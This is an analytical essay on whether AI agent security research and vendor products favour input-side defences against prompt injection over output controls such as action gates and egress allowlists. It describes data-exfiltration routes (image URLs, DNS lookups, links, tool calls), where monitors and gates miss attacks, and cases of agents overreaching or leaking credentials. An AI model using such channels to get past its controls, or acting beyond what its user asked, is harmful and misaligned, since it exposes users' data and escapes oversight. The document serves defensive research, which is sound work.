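# Input Controls and Output Controls in AI Safety: Is the Attention Uneven?

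## How information enters and leaves an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out with tools over several steps. People use agents to sort mail, research questions on the web and write software. In each of these jobs, the agent reads material that strangers wrote and then acts with its user's access. A stranger can therefore plant text that steers the agent, often to exfiltrate data, which means sending it to someone not entitled to it. Defenders can inspect what the model is about to read, or they can restrict what happens afterwards. Some security researchers hold that the field has worked hard on inspection and neglected restriction. Testing that claim requires defining inputs and outputs carefully, because they overlap in an agent.

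### The model, its context and its tools

A language model takes text as input and produces more text. Its input, called the context, consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results the surrounding software has added. The model receives all of this as a single sequence.

To send an email, a model emits a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the cycle. The developer lists the available tools and the arguments each one takes. The model returns a block that names a tool and fills in the arguments, the developer's program runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools. Ordinary software can refuse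 a request before it is carried out, but the developer does not always control that step. For web search and page fetching, Anthropic's servers run the tool, and the developer normally learns what ran only afterward.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, where someone tricks a model into saying things its developer has forbidden.

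A direct injection arrives through the user's own input, while an indirect injection arrives in material the agent reads while working. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form when chat products had only just begun to read web pages. The user who enters a direct injection may not be the attacker. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a controlled exercise at the company in February 2026, in which a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to paste a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The company's model-level defences rely on the user's wishes as their reference point, and here the user had supplied the instruction.

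Injection works because nothing in the context reliably separates instructions the agent should follow from text it should only read. Removing every instruction from outside text would not solve the problem. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a tool's documentation is outside text, yet it must change the agent's behaviour for the agent to learn to use the tool.

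### Ways in and ways out

Information enters an AI agent through anything that ends up in its context, including what the user types and the text of web pages, even parts that no person looks at. Some assistants fetch a preview of any link that comes up in conversation, which adds the page's title and hidden description to the context without anyone asking for them. Emails, shared files and code repositories bring in text from whoever can write to them. Tool results do the same, even when the tool itself is sound. Anthropic gives the example of a vetted connector to the code-hosting site GitHub that loads a poisoned README file. Memory is the slowest route, because an agent that saves notes between sessions reloads them at the start of each one, along with any hostile instruction that got into them.

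The ways out are more various, and several of them do not look like communication at all.

| Exit | What carries the data | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | The words on the screen | Someone reads it or passes it on |
| Image in a reply or message | The image's web address | The viewer's program fetches the image on display |
| Link | The link's address | A click, or an automatic preview |
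| Tool call | The arguments, such as the body of an email | The tool runs |
| Network request from code | The address or the content sent | A program that the agent started |
| Name lookup | The host name | Any attempt to contact that host |
| Commit or shared document | The file's contents | Anyone with access opens it |
| Log | The stored record | Anyone with access reads it |

Several of these rows involve web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser requesting a page sends the site the full address, and that sites commonly keep those addresses in their logs. An attacker who gets a secret written into an address can later read it in those logs. Requests for images often come from the user's own browser, so restrictions on the agent's machine don't apply to them. Willison (2024) described how a chat program that automatically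 previews posted links can leak whatever a link's address contains before anyone clicks.

Information can also leave through name lookups, which are easy to forget. Before a computer contacts a host, it asks the domain name system for the host's numerical address, and that query can reach a server that the domain's owner runs. A secret placed in the host name can therefore leak even if a firewall then blocks the connection. Information can also leave through covert channels, which are routes that nobody intended for communication. Microsoft (2025) gives a minimal example in which an attacker learns one bit by observing whether the agent called a certain tool.

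Systems with several agents also have internal routes. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs and stored files. In its tests, 68.8% of messages between agents contained data that the task did not require, compared with 27.2% of final outputs. These rates measure exposure. A message between two agents in one company's system has not reached an outsider, though it may later appear in a log that an outsider can read.

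### Where a control can act

An input-side control inspects or alters what the model is about to read. Microsoft does both. Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injections, flags suspect text, while Spotlighting alters outside text, for instance by putting a marker character between the words. A model-level control is training or standing instructions meant to make the model itself resist bad requests. Spotlighting is partly a model-level control too, since the markers do little unless the system prompt explains them.

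Output-side controls act on what the model has produced, but otherwise have little in common. A reply filter is a program that scans the model's text and blocks forbidden content. An action gate allows or blocks each tool call before it runs. An egress control limits where outgoing traffic can go and what it can carry, often with an allowlist, which permits listed destinations and blocks all others.

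In much of the literature, "output" means only the reply. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) criticise research on injection as too "output-centric" in this sense, and they want more attention to outgoing traffic. They put a secret in the context of an agent that summarised web pages, and planted instructions in the pages. Over 480 runs, the agent sent the secret out about 89% of the time. Checks on the text of the reply missed 95% of the successful attacks, because the user still received a harmless-looking answer. The 89% is a poor guide to a current commercial product, because the model was small, its system prompt was minimal and the secret was in plain view. The 95% has a firmer basis, because a filter that reads replies does not inspect requests that leave by another route.

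Action gates and egress controls also fail differently. A gate can compare a proposed action with what the user asked for, but a script it approves may contact servers that the gate had no information about. An egress control covers that traffic whatever caused it, but it cannot determine whether the user wanted a particular message sent to a permitted destination.

Microsoft groups its defences by whether they prevent an injection, detect it or limit its impact. Anthropic groups its defences by whether they protect the agent's environment, the model or the outside content. Neither scheme maps neatly onto inputs and outputs, which makes it harder to count the controls on each side.

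### Where the border blurs

When an agent runs for more than one step, its outputs become its inputs. It fetches a page (an output) and reads the result (an input). It also writes notes to memory and loads them later. Willison (2026) describes two cases. In the first, the researcher Håkon Måløy found that Microsoft's Copilot for Word could copy hidden instructions from a source document into the document it was drafting, which could then pass them on in the same way. In the second, which involved no attacker, OpenAI found that a model in training had added invented instructions to itself while summarising its own long context. The company observed no change in behaviour afterwards.

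Some monitoring systems deliberately cover both inputs and outputs. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most requests for the user's approval, has one layer "for what Claude reads" and another "for what Claude does", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A probe scans tool results before they enter the context, and a separate classifier judges riskier tool calls before they run. The classifier also reads the user's messages, but Anthropic withholds the tool results from it so that injected text cannot sway it. Anthropic also tried a version that saw only the tool calls, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. An action gate may therefore need some of the input to judge the output, but it is still an output control because it blocks actions.

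Agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes pose a different problem. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that rules about individual clicks and keystrokes make little sense, because the effect of a click is not clear from the click alone. One project they describe instead checks the web requests that the clicks produce, which makes an action gate similar to an egress control.

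### A mail assistant and a hostile message

For example, a mail assistant might be able to read its user's inbox, fetch web pages and send mail. The user asks it to summarize the morning's messages. One of them is from a stranger, who opens in a friendly way and then asks the assistant to find a private login code in the inbox and pass it on.

| Step | What happens | What could act |
|---|---|---|
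| 1 | The mail tool returns the morning's messages | Input-side control: flags the stranger's message or marks it as outside text |
| 2 | The model reads the request along with everything else | Model-level control: training makes the model disregard it |
| 3 | The model emits a tool call to search the inbox for the code | Action gate: refuses a search that the summary does not need |
| 4a | The model emits a call to mail the code to the stranger | Action gate: refuses a recipient the user never named, or asks the user |
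| 4b | Alternatively, it emits a call to fetch a page whose address contains the code | Action gate or egress control: refuses the address |
| 5 | The model writes a normal summary | Reply filter: finds nothing to block |

It is hard to intervene at step 3, because a mail assistant is supposed to search the inbox. Step 4a is much easier to recognize as suspicious, because the message goes to a recipient nobody mentioned. A network allowlist would not help there, since the stolen code leaves through the same mail server as every legitimate message, so the restriction has to apply to recipients. The reply filter can help only if the code appears in the reply, either in the text or in an image URL.

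*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built on a very similar set-up. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to have a simulated assistant send an unauthorised email. To win, a message had to reach the model, escape detection and trigger the mail tool with the right arguments. The organisers counted correct tool calls separately from full successes, because many messages that triggered the tool had also triggered a detector. All the defences worked on the incoming text, the model's instructions or its internal activity as it read, and none restricted whom the assistant could write to. An allowlist of recipients would have defeated every entry and ended the contest, so it was sensible to leave out this output control when the purpose was to study injection.

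### Two factors

The mail example suggests a simple way to break up the risk from one hostile message:

P(leak) = P(instruction followed) × P(a usable exit is open, given that it was followed)

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the same division between a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. It says an attacker needs both. Input-side and model-level controls lower the first factor, while action gates and egress controls lower the second. Reply filters also lower the second when information leaves through the reply.

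Suppose, hypothetically, that the model follows a hostile instruction 10% of the time and a usable exit is open in 80% of deployments. The chance of a leak is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. Cutting either probability to a tenth of its value lowers that to 0.8%, so the two improvements are equally effective against a single message. Now suppose the attacker sends twenty messages, each an independent chance to fool the model, while the exit stays either open or closed throughout. If the model follows hostile instructions only 1% of the time, the chance that at least one message works is 1 − 0.99^20, about 18%, and the chance of a leak is about 15%. If instead the model is unchanged but a usable exit is open in only 8% of deployments, the chance of a leak is (1 − 0.90^20) × 0.08, about 7%. Reducing open exits helps more in this case because repeated attempts raise the chance of fooling the model but not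 the chance that an exit is open.

Only measurement can show how closely real systems match that assumption. The first factor appears to grow with repetition. Anthropic reports that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. But exits are not always fixed. An action gate that is itself a language model can err on one call and not on the next, and a determined attacker will look for a second exit when the first is shut. Test results can also combine the two factors. Willison reports that in 2026 a firm commissioned by Anthropic made 720 injection attempts against Claude models running auto mode, none of which succeeded. Auto mode includes an action gate, so this result reflects the product of the two factors, not the model's resistance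 alone.

The formula covers confidentiality, meaning protection against improper disclosure, but not integrity, meaning protection against improper change. An agent can delete files on a stranger's orders without sending any data out, so an egress control will not stop it, though an action gate might. The formula also leaves out leaks that involve no hostile instruction, which an injection detector would not catch. For example, Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that tried to share a script through a public code-sharing service to debug it.

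### The lethal trifecta and the claim under test

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb that an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A stranger cannot plant an instruction if the agent reads no untrusted content, and the second factor in the formula is zero if the agent cannot communicate externally. The formula assumes the agent has access to private data, since otherwise there is nothing worth stealing. The mail assistant has all three, and a single email tool would be enough to provide them.

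Each part can be removed or restricted, but this makes the agent less useful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes an email agent much like the one above. Its operator could let it process mail only from trusted senders, narrow its access to the inbox, or allow outgoing mail only to approved recipients. Willison's own concern was with people who combine tools from different makers, because no single vendor can then remove a part. He also remarked that when researchers reported such flaws in finished products, the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave.

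That remark seems to conflict with the claim that the field neglects outputs. The claim could mean that researchers and developers do more work on inputs than on outputs, which counting papers and documented controls can partly settle. It could also mean that they do too little work on outputs for the risk involved, which depends on how much further work at each end would reduce that risk. The first could be true and the second false if detecting injections is a hard research problem while blocking the routes by which data leaves is routine engineering that seldom needs a paper. The second could also be true without the first, if effort is evenly split but easy and effective limits on outgoing data go unused.

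Both versions also depend on how model-level controls are classified. Christodorescu and colleagues say that current efforts to secure agents rely primarily on hardening the model, which is neither a filter on inputs nor a limit on outputs. Such training lowers the same factor as an input filter does, so the imbalance may look large if the training is counted as an input control and small if it is left out.

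## What counts of research papers show

Counting papers can show whether researchers work more on inputs than on outputs, if the count's labels fit that question. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct answer. It sorts 274 papers and records where each defence acts. In its main count, input defences outnumber output defences by more than three to one. But that ratio depends heavily on where the survey draws the line between the two, and other figures suggest a more specific shortage, of defences that stop data from leaving.

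### How the survey chose and labelled papers

The current version of the survey covers January 2023 to May 2026. The team searched four databases for papers that combined a term for agents with a term for security, such as "prompt injection" or "hardening". They also went through the proceedings of leading security and AI conferences by hand and followed citations to and from the papers they had found. To qualify, a paper had to be mainly about agents built on language models and have substantial technical content on security. Work on the safety of language models in general did not qualify.

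That last rule probably makes the field look more balanced than it is, because it excludes papers on injection filters for chat models unless they also deal with agents. Researchers have designed many such filters, so a count of everything written on language models would likely lean further towards input controls.

Each paper falls into one or more of three categories: 113 papers cover using agents for security work, 86 cover threats to agents, and 123 cover defences. For each category, one author labelled the papers, a second checked the labels, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 123 defence papers, 31 neither propose nor evaluate a defence technique, so the analysis of defences covers only the other 92. The labels have been released as a table with one row per paper, so anyone can sort the papers differently.

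### Before and after computation

In 72 of those 92 papers (78.3%), the main defence comes before the model computes, and in the other 20 (21.7%) it comes after. Defences in the first group include cleaning the input, rewriting prompts as they arrive, hardening the system prompt against hostile text, and training the model to resist attack. Those in the second include auditing tool calls, monitoring execution and checking actions against a policy. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that monitoring after computation is comparatively underexplored.

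However, a control applied before computation is not necessarily an input control. Training, for instance, is a model-level control. An agent also computes many times in one task, so a tool result arrives after one computation and before the next. This makes defences such as AgentSentry, which protects against indirect injection, hard to classify. AgentSentry looks for signs that outside content has shifted the agent's intent, and removes the contaminated material before the agent acts. The survey reasonably cites it both among the input filters and as a leading example of defence after computation.

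The survey also classifies each paper only by its main defence, and it warns that the split therefore doesn't measure how many defences work at both points.

Their other figures show how much this matters. Thirty of the 92 papers use capability scoping, which gives an agent only the permissions its task needs. Only 20 papers in all count as acting after computation, so at least ten of those thirty must count as acting before it. There is a case for that label, because someone sets the permissions before the agent starts. But the permissions take effect when the agent tries to use a tool, which makes them an output-side control. (Some of the ten may use capability scoping only as a secondary measure, in which case their placement reflects something else.)

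For the two groups to be equal, 26 of the 72 papers (just over a third) would have to move from one to the other. From the printed totals, we know only that at least ten papers are candidates for such a move. There could be many more, so we can't tell whether a stricter reading would move 26. Removing model training from the first group would also narrow the gap, but it wouldn't add any papers to the output side.

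### Sorting by technique

The survey also assigns each of the 92 papers to one or more of ten strategies, which produces 212 labels, or about 2.3 per paper. These labels describe what a defence does rather than when it acts, so they are easier to divide between inputs and outputs.

| Strategy | Papers | Side on which it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by a second model | 49 | Both: reads inputs and proposed actions |
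| Capability scoping | 30 | Output |
| Input cleaning and filtering | 29 | Input |
| Sandboxing or formal verification | 25 | Output |
| Simulated attacks | 20 | Neither: a way of testing |
| Structured queries, which separate instructions from data | 18 | Input |
| Cryptographic checks on the origin and integrity of data | 17 | Unclear, perhaps input |
| Agreement among several agents, and "vaccine seeding" | 13 | Unclear |
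| Cleaning stored data, and differential privacy | 6 | Mostly input |
| Moving targets, which keep changing the agent's settings | 5 | Unclear, perhaps input |

Among the strategies that fall clearly on one side, inputs have 47 labels and outputs have 55. The tilt towards inputs has disappeared.

This sorting also involves judgement. If the cryptographic checks, the cleaning of stored data and the moving targets all count as input-side, inputs lead by 75 to 55, a share of 58%. How monitoring is counted matters most, because it is the largest group and covers both inputs and outputs. If all 49 monitoring labels also count as input-side, the input share rises to 69%. If they count as output-side instead, and the unclear groups are left out, it falls to 31%. No version reaches 78%, but this range is too wide to support a firm statement in either direction.

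Labels also count a minor component of a defence the same as its main idea, which the single placement was meant to avoid. The two counts therefore measure slightly different things, and they could both be right if researchers often add an output-side control to a system whose main novelty lies elsewhere.

### What attackers want and what defenders target

None of the ten strategies is named for egress. Some egress controls probably fall under sandboxing, since a sandbox can restrict the network as well as the file system. The survey's discussion of runtime protection also mentions ShieldNet, which monitors an agent's network traffic for signs of malicious tools. Because egress has no category of its own, readers can't use the survey to count this work, but they also can't conclude that it is missing.

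Threat papers give data theft much more prominence than defence papers do. Of the 79 threat papers that state an attacker's objective, 46.8% include data exfiltration, second only to making the agent take an unauthorised action, at 65.8%. A paper can state several objectives. Exfiltration is not among the main targets of the 81 defence papers for which one can be identified. Thirty of those papers target injection, and 18 target manipulation of the agent, which covers tool misuse and gaining extra privileges. Another 15 deal with poisoning and extraction, which the survey illustrates with hostile content planted in an agent's memory. The remaining 18 cover jailbreaks and three smaller classes.

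Injection is a method of attack and exfiltration is one possible result, so a defence that stops an injection also stops any leak that depended on it. The counts therefore don't mean that 37 papers study stealing data and none study stopping it. A paper that targets injection also may not filter inputs. Among the 30 papers that target injection, the most common main defence is structured queries, with eight papers, followed by capability scoping, with seven.

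The survey also finds only three papers on exfiltration in its review of agents for offensive security. This figure is easy to misread because the papers concern agents that break into other people's systems, not agents that leak their own users' data.

### What attack papers measure

Shahriar and colleagues list eight entry points through which an attack can reach an agent. Seventy-four threat papers describe an attack specifically enough to match it to an entry point. The user's query and the system prompt together are the target in 56.8% of them. Tool responses are the target in 24 papers, observations of the environment (such as a web page's structure or a screenshot) in 20, retrieved documents in 17, and messages between agents in only five.

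Benchmarks have a different emphasis. Of the 25 threat papers that measure weaknesses rather than introduce new attacks, 14 test tool responses, the route for indirect injection, and nine test user queries. Only one tests persistent memory and none tests messages between agents, the internal routes that El Yagoubi and colleagues found so leaky.

The survey has no matching breakdown of exits. It reports how many attacks came in through a retrieved document, but not how many sent data out through an image URL or a DNS lookup. *AgentLeak*, which covers seven channels, shows that researchers can record exits.

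The papers' main results also bear on outputs. Sixty-six of the 86 threat papers (76.7%) lead with an attack success rate or an equivalent. Only 19 of those 66 also report how well the agent did its ordinary work under the same attack. Readers need that figure to judge whether a restriction is worth any loss in ordinary work.

Attack success can be measured in more than one way. In WASP, a benchmark for web agents, injections diverted the agent in up to 85.7% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16.7%. The first figure is roughly the chance that the agent follows a hostile instruction, while the second also depends on whether it can carry the instruction out. WASP attributes the difference to "security by incompetence", meaning that the agents tried to do what the attacker wanted and failed. A more capable agent would lose that protection, but an action gate would remain.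 A study that reports only the first figure can't show any benefit from an output-side control, because the control acts after the agent has been diverted.

According to the survey, two widely used tests, Agent Security Bench and AgentHarm, run simulated or synthetic tools instead of real services. If a mail tool only simulates sending a message, no traffic leaves the machine, so the test can't show whether a network rule would have blocked the message.

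### Integrity ahead of confidentiality

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) makes a much smaller comparison, which may indicate where the neglect lies. It covers seven defences that put a check between the model and its actions, all of which are output controls under the broad definition of outputs. For each, it records whether the defence protects integrity, whether it protects confidentiality, and how it deals with indirect leaks through covert channels.

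| Defence | Integrity | Confidentiality | Indirect leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-LLM | Yes | Partial | Not addressed |
| CaMeL | Yes | Yes | Its own authors demonstrate some |
| FIDES | Yes | Yes | Improves on earlier work, with trade-offs |
| Progent | Yes | Partial | Not applicable |
| Conseca | Yes | Partial | Risk from hostile planning |
| RTBAS | Yes | Yes | Partly handled by rules of thumb |
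| FORGE | Yes | Partial | Depends on the policy |

All seven systems cover integrity, but only CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS fully cover confidentiality. Those three label data and check the labels when the agent calls a tool. Narisetty and colleagues call confidentiality and indirect leaks "the weak columns" and say most of these systems handle exfiltration poorly.

This fits the order of objectives in the attack papers, where unauthorised actions come ahead of data theft. It also makes the original claim more precise, because researchers have built many controls on what an agent does but fewer on what information its permitted actions carry. A gate may correctly allow the agent to send a report to a colleague but fail to detect a password in the report.

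The sample is only seven systems, chosen because the authors consider them the principal ones, and the marks are based on the systems' own published descriptions. A system marked "partial" may still give useful protection. For example, a gate that blocks mail to strangers prevents many secrets from leaking, even if it has no information about which data is secret.

According to the same paper, the first generation of defences was designed to recognise malicious text, while work from 2024 to 2026 has converged on enforcing rules outside the model. If that is right, a survey that adds up papers from 2023 onwards mixes an older emphasis on inputs with a newer one on actions, and its total can hide the change.

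### Other surveys

Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, reviewed 247 papers and recorded every stage of an agent's work that each paper addresses. The input stage appears in 225 papers, tool execution in 209 and output in 151. Because a tool call is also an output in the broad sense, at least 209 papers deal with the output side, nearly as many as deal with input. These totals include attack papers, so they measure how often researchers discuss each stage rather than how often they propose defences for it. A study of an injection that ends in a harmful tool call counts towards both input and tool execution, even if it proposes no defence at either stage.

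The same survey looks more lopsided on threats. Prompt injection appears in 142 papers and data exfiltration in 31, or about 13% of all papers. That 13% is much lower than the 46.8% in the survey by Shahriar and colleagues, partly because their figure is a share only of threat papers that state an objective. The surveys also categorize exfiltration differently. Ling and colleagues list it as a family of threats alongside injection, whereas Shahriar and colleagues treat it as something an attacker may want from any kind of attack. Under Ling and colleagues' scheme, a paper about an injection that steals data could easily be counted only as injection.

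A third survey, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari's *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), gives the strongest figure for an imbalance. Of the 85 papers it covers, 65.9% dealt with weaknesses in how an agent takes in information, and only four (4.7%) dealt with weaknesses in how it acts. The survey's figures for defences are far more even. Of 17 defence studies, about 70% use runtime controls such as sandboxes and policy checks, and about 60% use filtering of inputs or outputs. Some use both runtime controls and filtering. Detection methods are less evenly split, as Hossain and colleagues say that most work at the input, and six of the ten they tabulate do.

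Researchers focus on the input much more when they study weaknesses than when they build defences. The imbalance is large in attack papers, but there may be hardly any in the defences.

The surveys disagree about the balance between attack and defence, which should be easier to count than the balance between inputs and outputs. Hossain and colleagues report 3.9 attack papers for every defence paper, based on 47 attack papers and 12 defence papers. Using all 17 of their defence studies would lower the ratio to about 2.8. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) includes 64 papers on attacks and 18 on defences, or about 3.6 to one. Ling and colleagues have 66 on attacks and 64 on defences, and Shahriar and colleagues have more papers on defences than on threats. All four surveys cover roughly the same few years, so much of the variation must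 come from search terms, entry rules and definitions. If those choices can change this ratio from nearly four to one to less than one to one, they can also change the split between inputs and outputs.

More than one survey has inclusion rules that favour papers on agents over papers on inputs. Ling and colleagues, for example, list generic prompt injection papers that involve no agent among their most common exclusions. The counts also become outdated quickly. Their collection grew from 42 papers in 2024 to 121 in 2025, and they found another 81 from the first four months of 2026.

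### Quality, industry and need

A count gives every paper the same weight. Of the 92 defence papers in the survey by Shahriar and colleagues, 36 discuss overhead only in qualitative or theoretical terms, and many of those proposals have not been tested at scale. Only 18 report security, usefulness, delay and computing overhead together. In Ling and colleagues' collection, 48 of the 64 defence papers are preprints. Ten input filters that a determined attacker can get past would also count for more than one reliable limit on outgoing data.

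Published papers also miss much of what companies do. Shahriar and colleagues say that the gaps they find, including the limited coverage of exfiltration, may be smaller in industry. Chu describes the 18 defence papers as a collection of published work, not a list of defences in use, and notes that the search left out most vendor advisories, reports of test attacks and talks at hacker conferences. Willison says that vendors usually fix leaks by blocking the route by which data leaves, and such fixes would mostly be reported in those sources, if anywhere.

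The number of papers on a problem also doesn't show how many it needs. Ling and colleagues distinguish a topic's popularity from the strength of its evidence and from its importance in real systems, and say that their totals mostly measure popularity. Hossain and colleagues argue that attacks on an agent's actions can do more damage than attacks on its inputs, despite receiving less study. Whether four papers are too few depends on how much of that damage routine engineering already prevents.

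## What developers disclose about their deployed controls

Companies usually describe the network rules on their own products in articles for customers and developers, not in research papers. Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all described output-side controls for their agents, alongside input filters and training. They explain in some detail what the controls do, but most of their figures are about injections and approvals, not outgoing data.

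### Controls in agent products

When OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex in May 2025, the agent had no internet access while it worked on a task. A month later, OpenAI let users turn on access, limit it to an allowlist of domains, and allow only the types of request meant for fetching data. Data can still leak under that last restriction, because the address of a fetched page can itself contain data. OpenAI's January 2026 article on links describes a different check for ChatGPT, which needs access to the open web. Before the agent fetches a link automatically, other software checks whether an independent web index already lists that exact address. An address that was public before the conversation began is unlikely to contain the user's secrets.

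In *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025), Google described a mixture of controls for its Gemini assistant. A classifier scans mail and files for injections, and added reminders tell the model to ignore hostile instructions. Other software removes suspicious links from replies and blocks outside images, and the user has to confirm some risky actions. In December 2025, Google added two controls for the agent in its Chrome browser. A second model judges each proposed action from a description of it, without seeing the text of the web page. A separate rule limits which sites the agent can read and which it can type into or click on.

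Microsoft reported in 2025 that it uses Prompt Shields and Spotlighting, and also blocks known routes for leaking data, such as images with data in their URLs. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) introduced rules controlling which destinations agents can connect to when customers run them on Microsoft's Foundry service. The rules are in preview, and Microsoft does not intend them for production use.

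| Date | Product | Control | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI Codex | No internet access during a task | Egress control |
| June 2025 | Google Gemini | Classifier for injections | Input-side |
| June 2025 | Google Gemini | Reminders to ignore hostile instructions | Model-level |
| June 2025 | Google Gemini | Removal of suspicious links and outside images | Reply filter |
| June 2025 | Google Gemini | Confirmation of risky actions | Action gate |
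| July 2025 | Microsoft Copilot | Prompt Shields and Spotlighting | Input-side, partly model-level |
| July 2025 | Microsoft Copilot | Blocks on images that could carry data | Reply filter |
| October 2025 | Claude Code | Sandbox with no network access by default | Egress control |
| December 2025 | Google Chrome | Second model that judges actions | Action gate |
| December 2025 | Google Chrome | Limits on which sites the agent can use | Egress control |
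| January 2026 | ChatGPT | Check on addresses before automatic fetching | Egress control |
| March 2026 | Claude Code auto mode | Scan of tool results | Input-side |
| March 2026 | Claude Code auto mode | Classifier for risky tool calls | Action gate |
| May 2026 | Claude Cowork | Allowlist for outgoing traffic | Egress control |
| September 2026 | Microsoft Foundry | Destination rules (preview) | Egress control |

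Each date is that of the launch or of the document describing the control. The rows are prominent examples, so their number is weak evidence about the balance of effort. They show that egress controls already existed at the start of the period, in a coding agent that needs to reach few destinations. Developers later added them to general assistants, browsers and office tools, where a fixed list of destinations is much harder to write.

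### Three ways of isolating Claude

In a May 2026 article on containment, Anthropic explains why it uses three different designs. In claude.ai, the company's chat product, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. The container relies on gVisor, software that sits between a program and the operating system, and its files disappear when the session ends. Code in the container cannot access the user's machine, so this design mainly protects Anthropic's servers and isolates customers from one another.

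Claude Code works on the user's own computer and needs access to files and a command line. At launch it could read freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox that the computer's operating system enforces. Inside it, the agent can read files but can write only within the project folder, and it has no network access by default. Because the agent can read files, protecting secrets depends in large part on the network rule.

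Claude Cowork is for general office work, and most of its users can't judge whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. The agent runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which can access only the folders the user has shared. Login credentials stay outside it. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, but any start-up failure made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept code execution inside, under the same file and network controls.

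Corporate customers noticed that isolation also prevented the security software on their computers from monitoring the agent. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that these don't replace live monitoring.

In the article, Anthropic also describes two ways to limit the damage an agent can do: supervising its actions and containing it. It says containment is "where Anthropic engineering has devoted the most effort". That is good evidence against the claim that developers neglect outputs, at least for one company, but it doesn't settle how attention is divided between inputs and outputs. Anthropic is comparing containment with supervision, and containment includes limits on files as well as on traffic. Anthropic also scans what tools return before the model reads it. It accepts the delay because once a poisoned result has steered an agent into sending data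 out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

### Approvals and an automatic approver

An approval prompt is an action gate with a person as the judge. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts. Anthropic also reports that users paid less attention as they saw more prompts, and that this problem appeared within weeks. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They had switched from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble, which works only if they can recognise those signs.

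The sandbox reduced the number of permission prompts by 84%, because many commands no longer need anyone's judgement when the network is closed and writing is confined to one folder. This output restriction made the product more convenient, although people often assume that such restrictions must make agents less useful. The 84% figure counts interruptions and doesn't show how many leaks the sandbox prevented.

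Since March 2026, users have also been able to leave approvals to auto mode, which uses a model as its action gate. The gate misses about 17% of overeager actions, meaning those that go beyond what the user asked for, and blocks about 0.4% of benign commands. Suppose 10 commands in 10,000 were overeager. The gate would stop about eight of them, let about two through, and block about 40 harmless commands, so only about one block in six would be justified.

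The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases, about nine of them misses, according to Anthropic's earlier article on auto mode. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases all involve agents that overreached on their own initiative, so the figure doesn't measure how well the gate stops an attacker.

### What system cards and other tests measure

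Developers publish a system card with a new model to report its safety tests. For agents, they usually report resistance to injection as the share of attacks that succeed or that the model resists. Anthropic's article on containment gives the same kind of figure for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures estimate the first factor in the risk of a leak, the chance that the model follows a hostile instruction.

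A test about stealing data can still measure only the model's resistance to attack. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and run code, included scenarios with web pages designed to make the agent send out private data. The score measured how well the agent resisted, so readers could not tell from it whether a network rule would have stopped the data if the agent had tried to send it.

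The closest thing to a leakage figure comes from Anthropic's article on auto mode. The company wrote 1,000 attempts to send data out and tested the action gate on them. The gate missed 5.7%. This measures an output-side control on a much larger sample than the 52 overeager actions. But the attempts were artificial, and the test didn't include the sandbox that can surround the gate.

A success rate is less informative for egress controls. A working allowlist would score near 100% on requests to unlisted destinations, but that score wouldn't show what the permitted destinations allow. In both egress failures that Anthropic recounts, the data left by a permitted path. More informative figures would include how many customers leave the network closed, how many destinations a typical allowlist contains, and how often users grant exceptions. Those figures would help estimate the second factor,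 the chance that a usable exit is open.

The AI Agent Index is an academic project that records what developers disclose about their agents. Its 2025 edition, published in February 2026, covered 30 agents. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. The long engineering articles from the biggest developers are therefore not representative of disclosure across the market.

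### Changes in research environments

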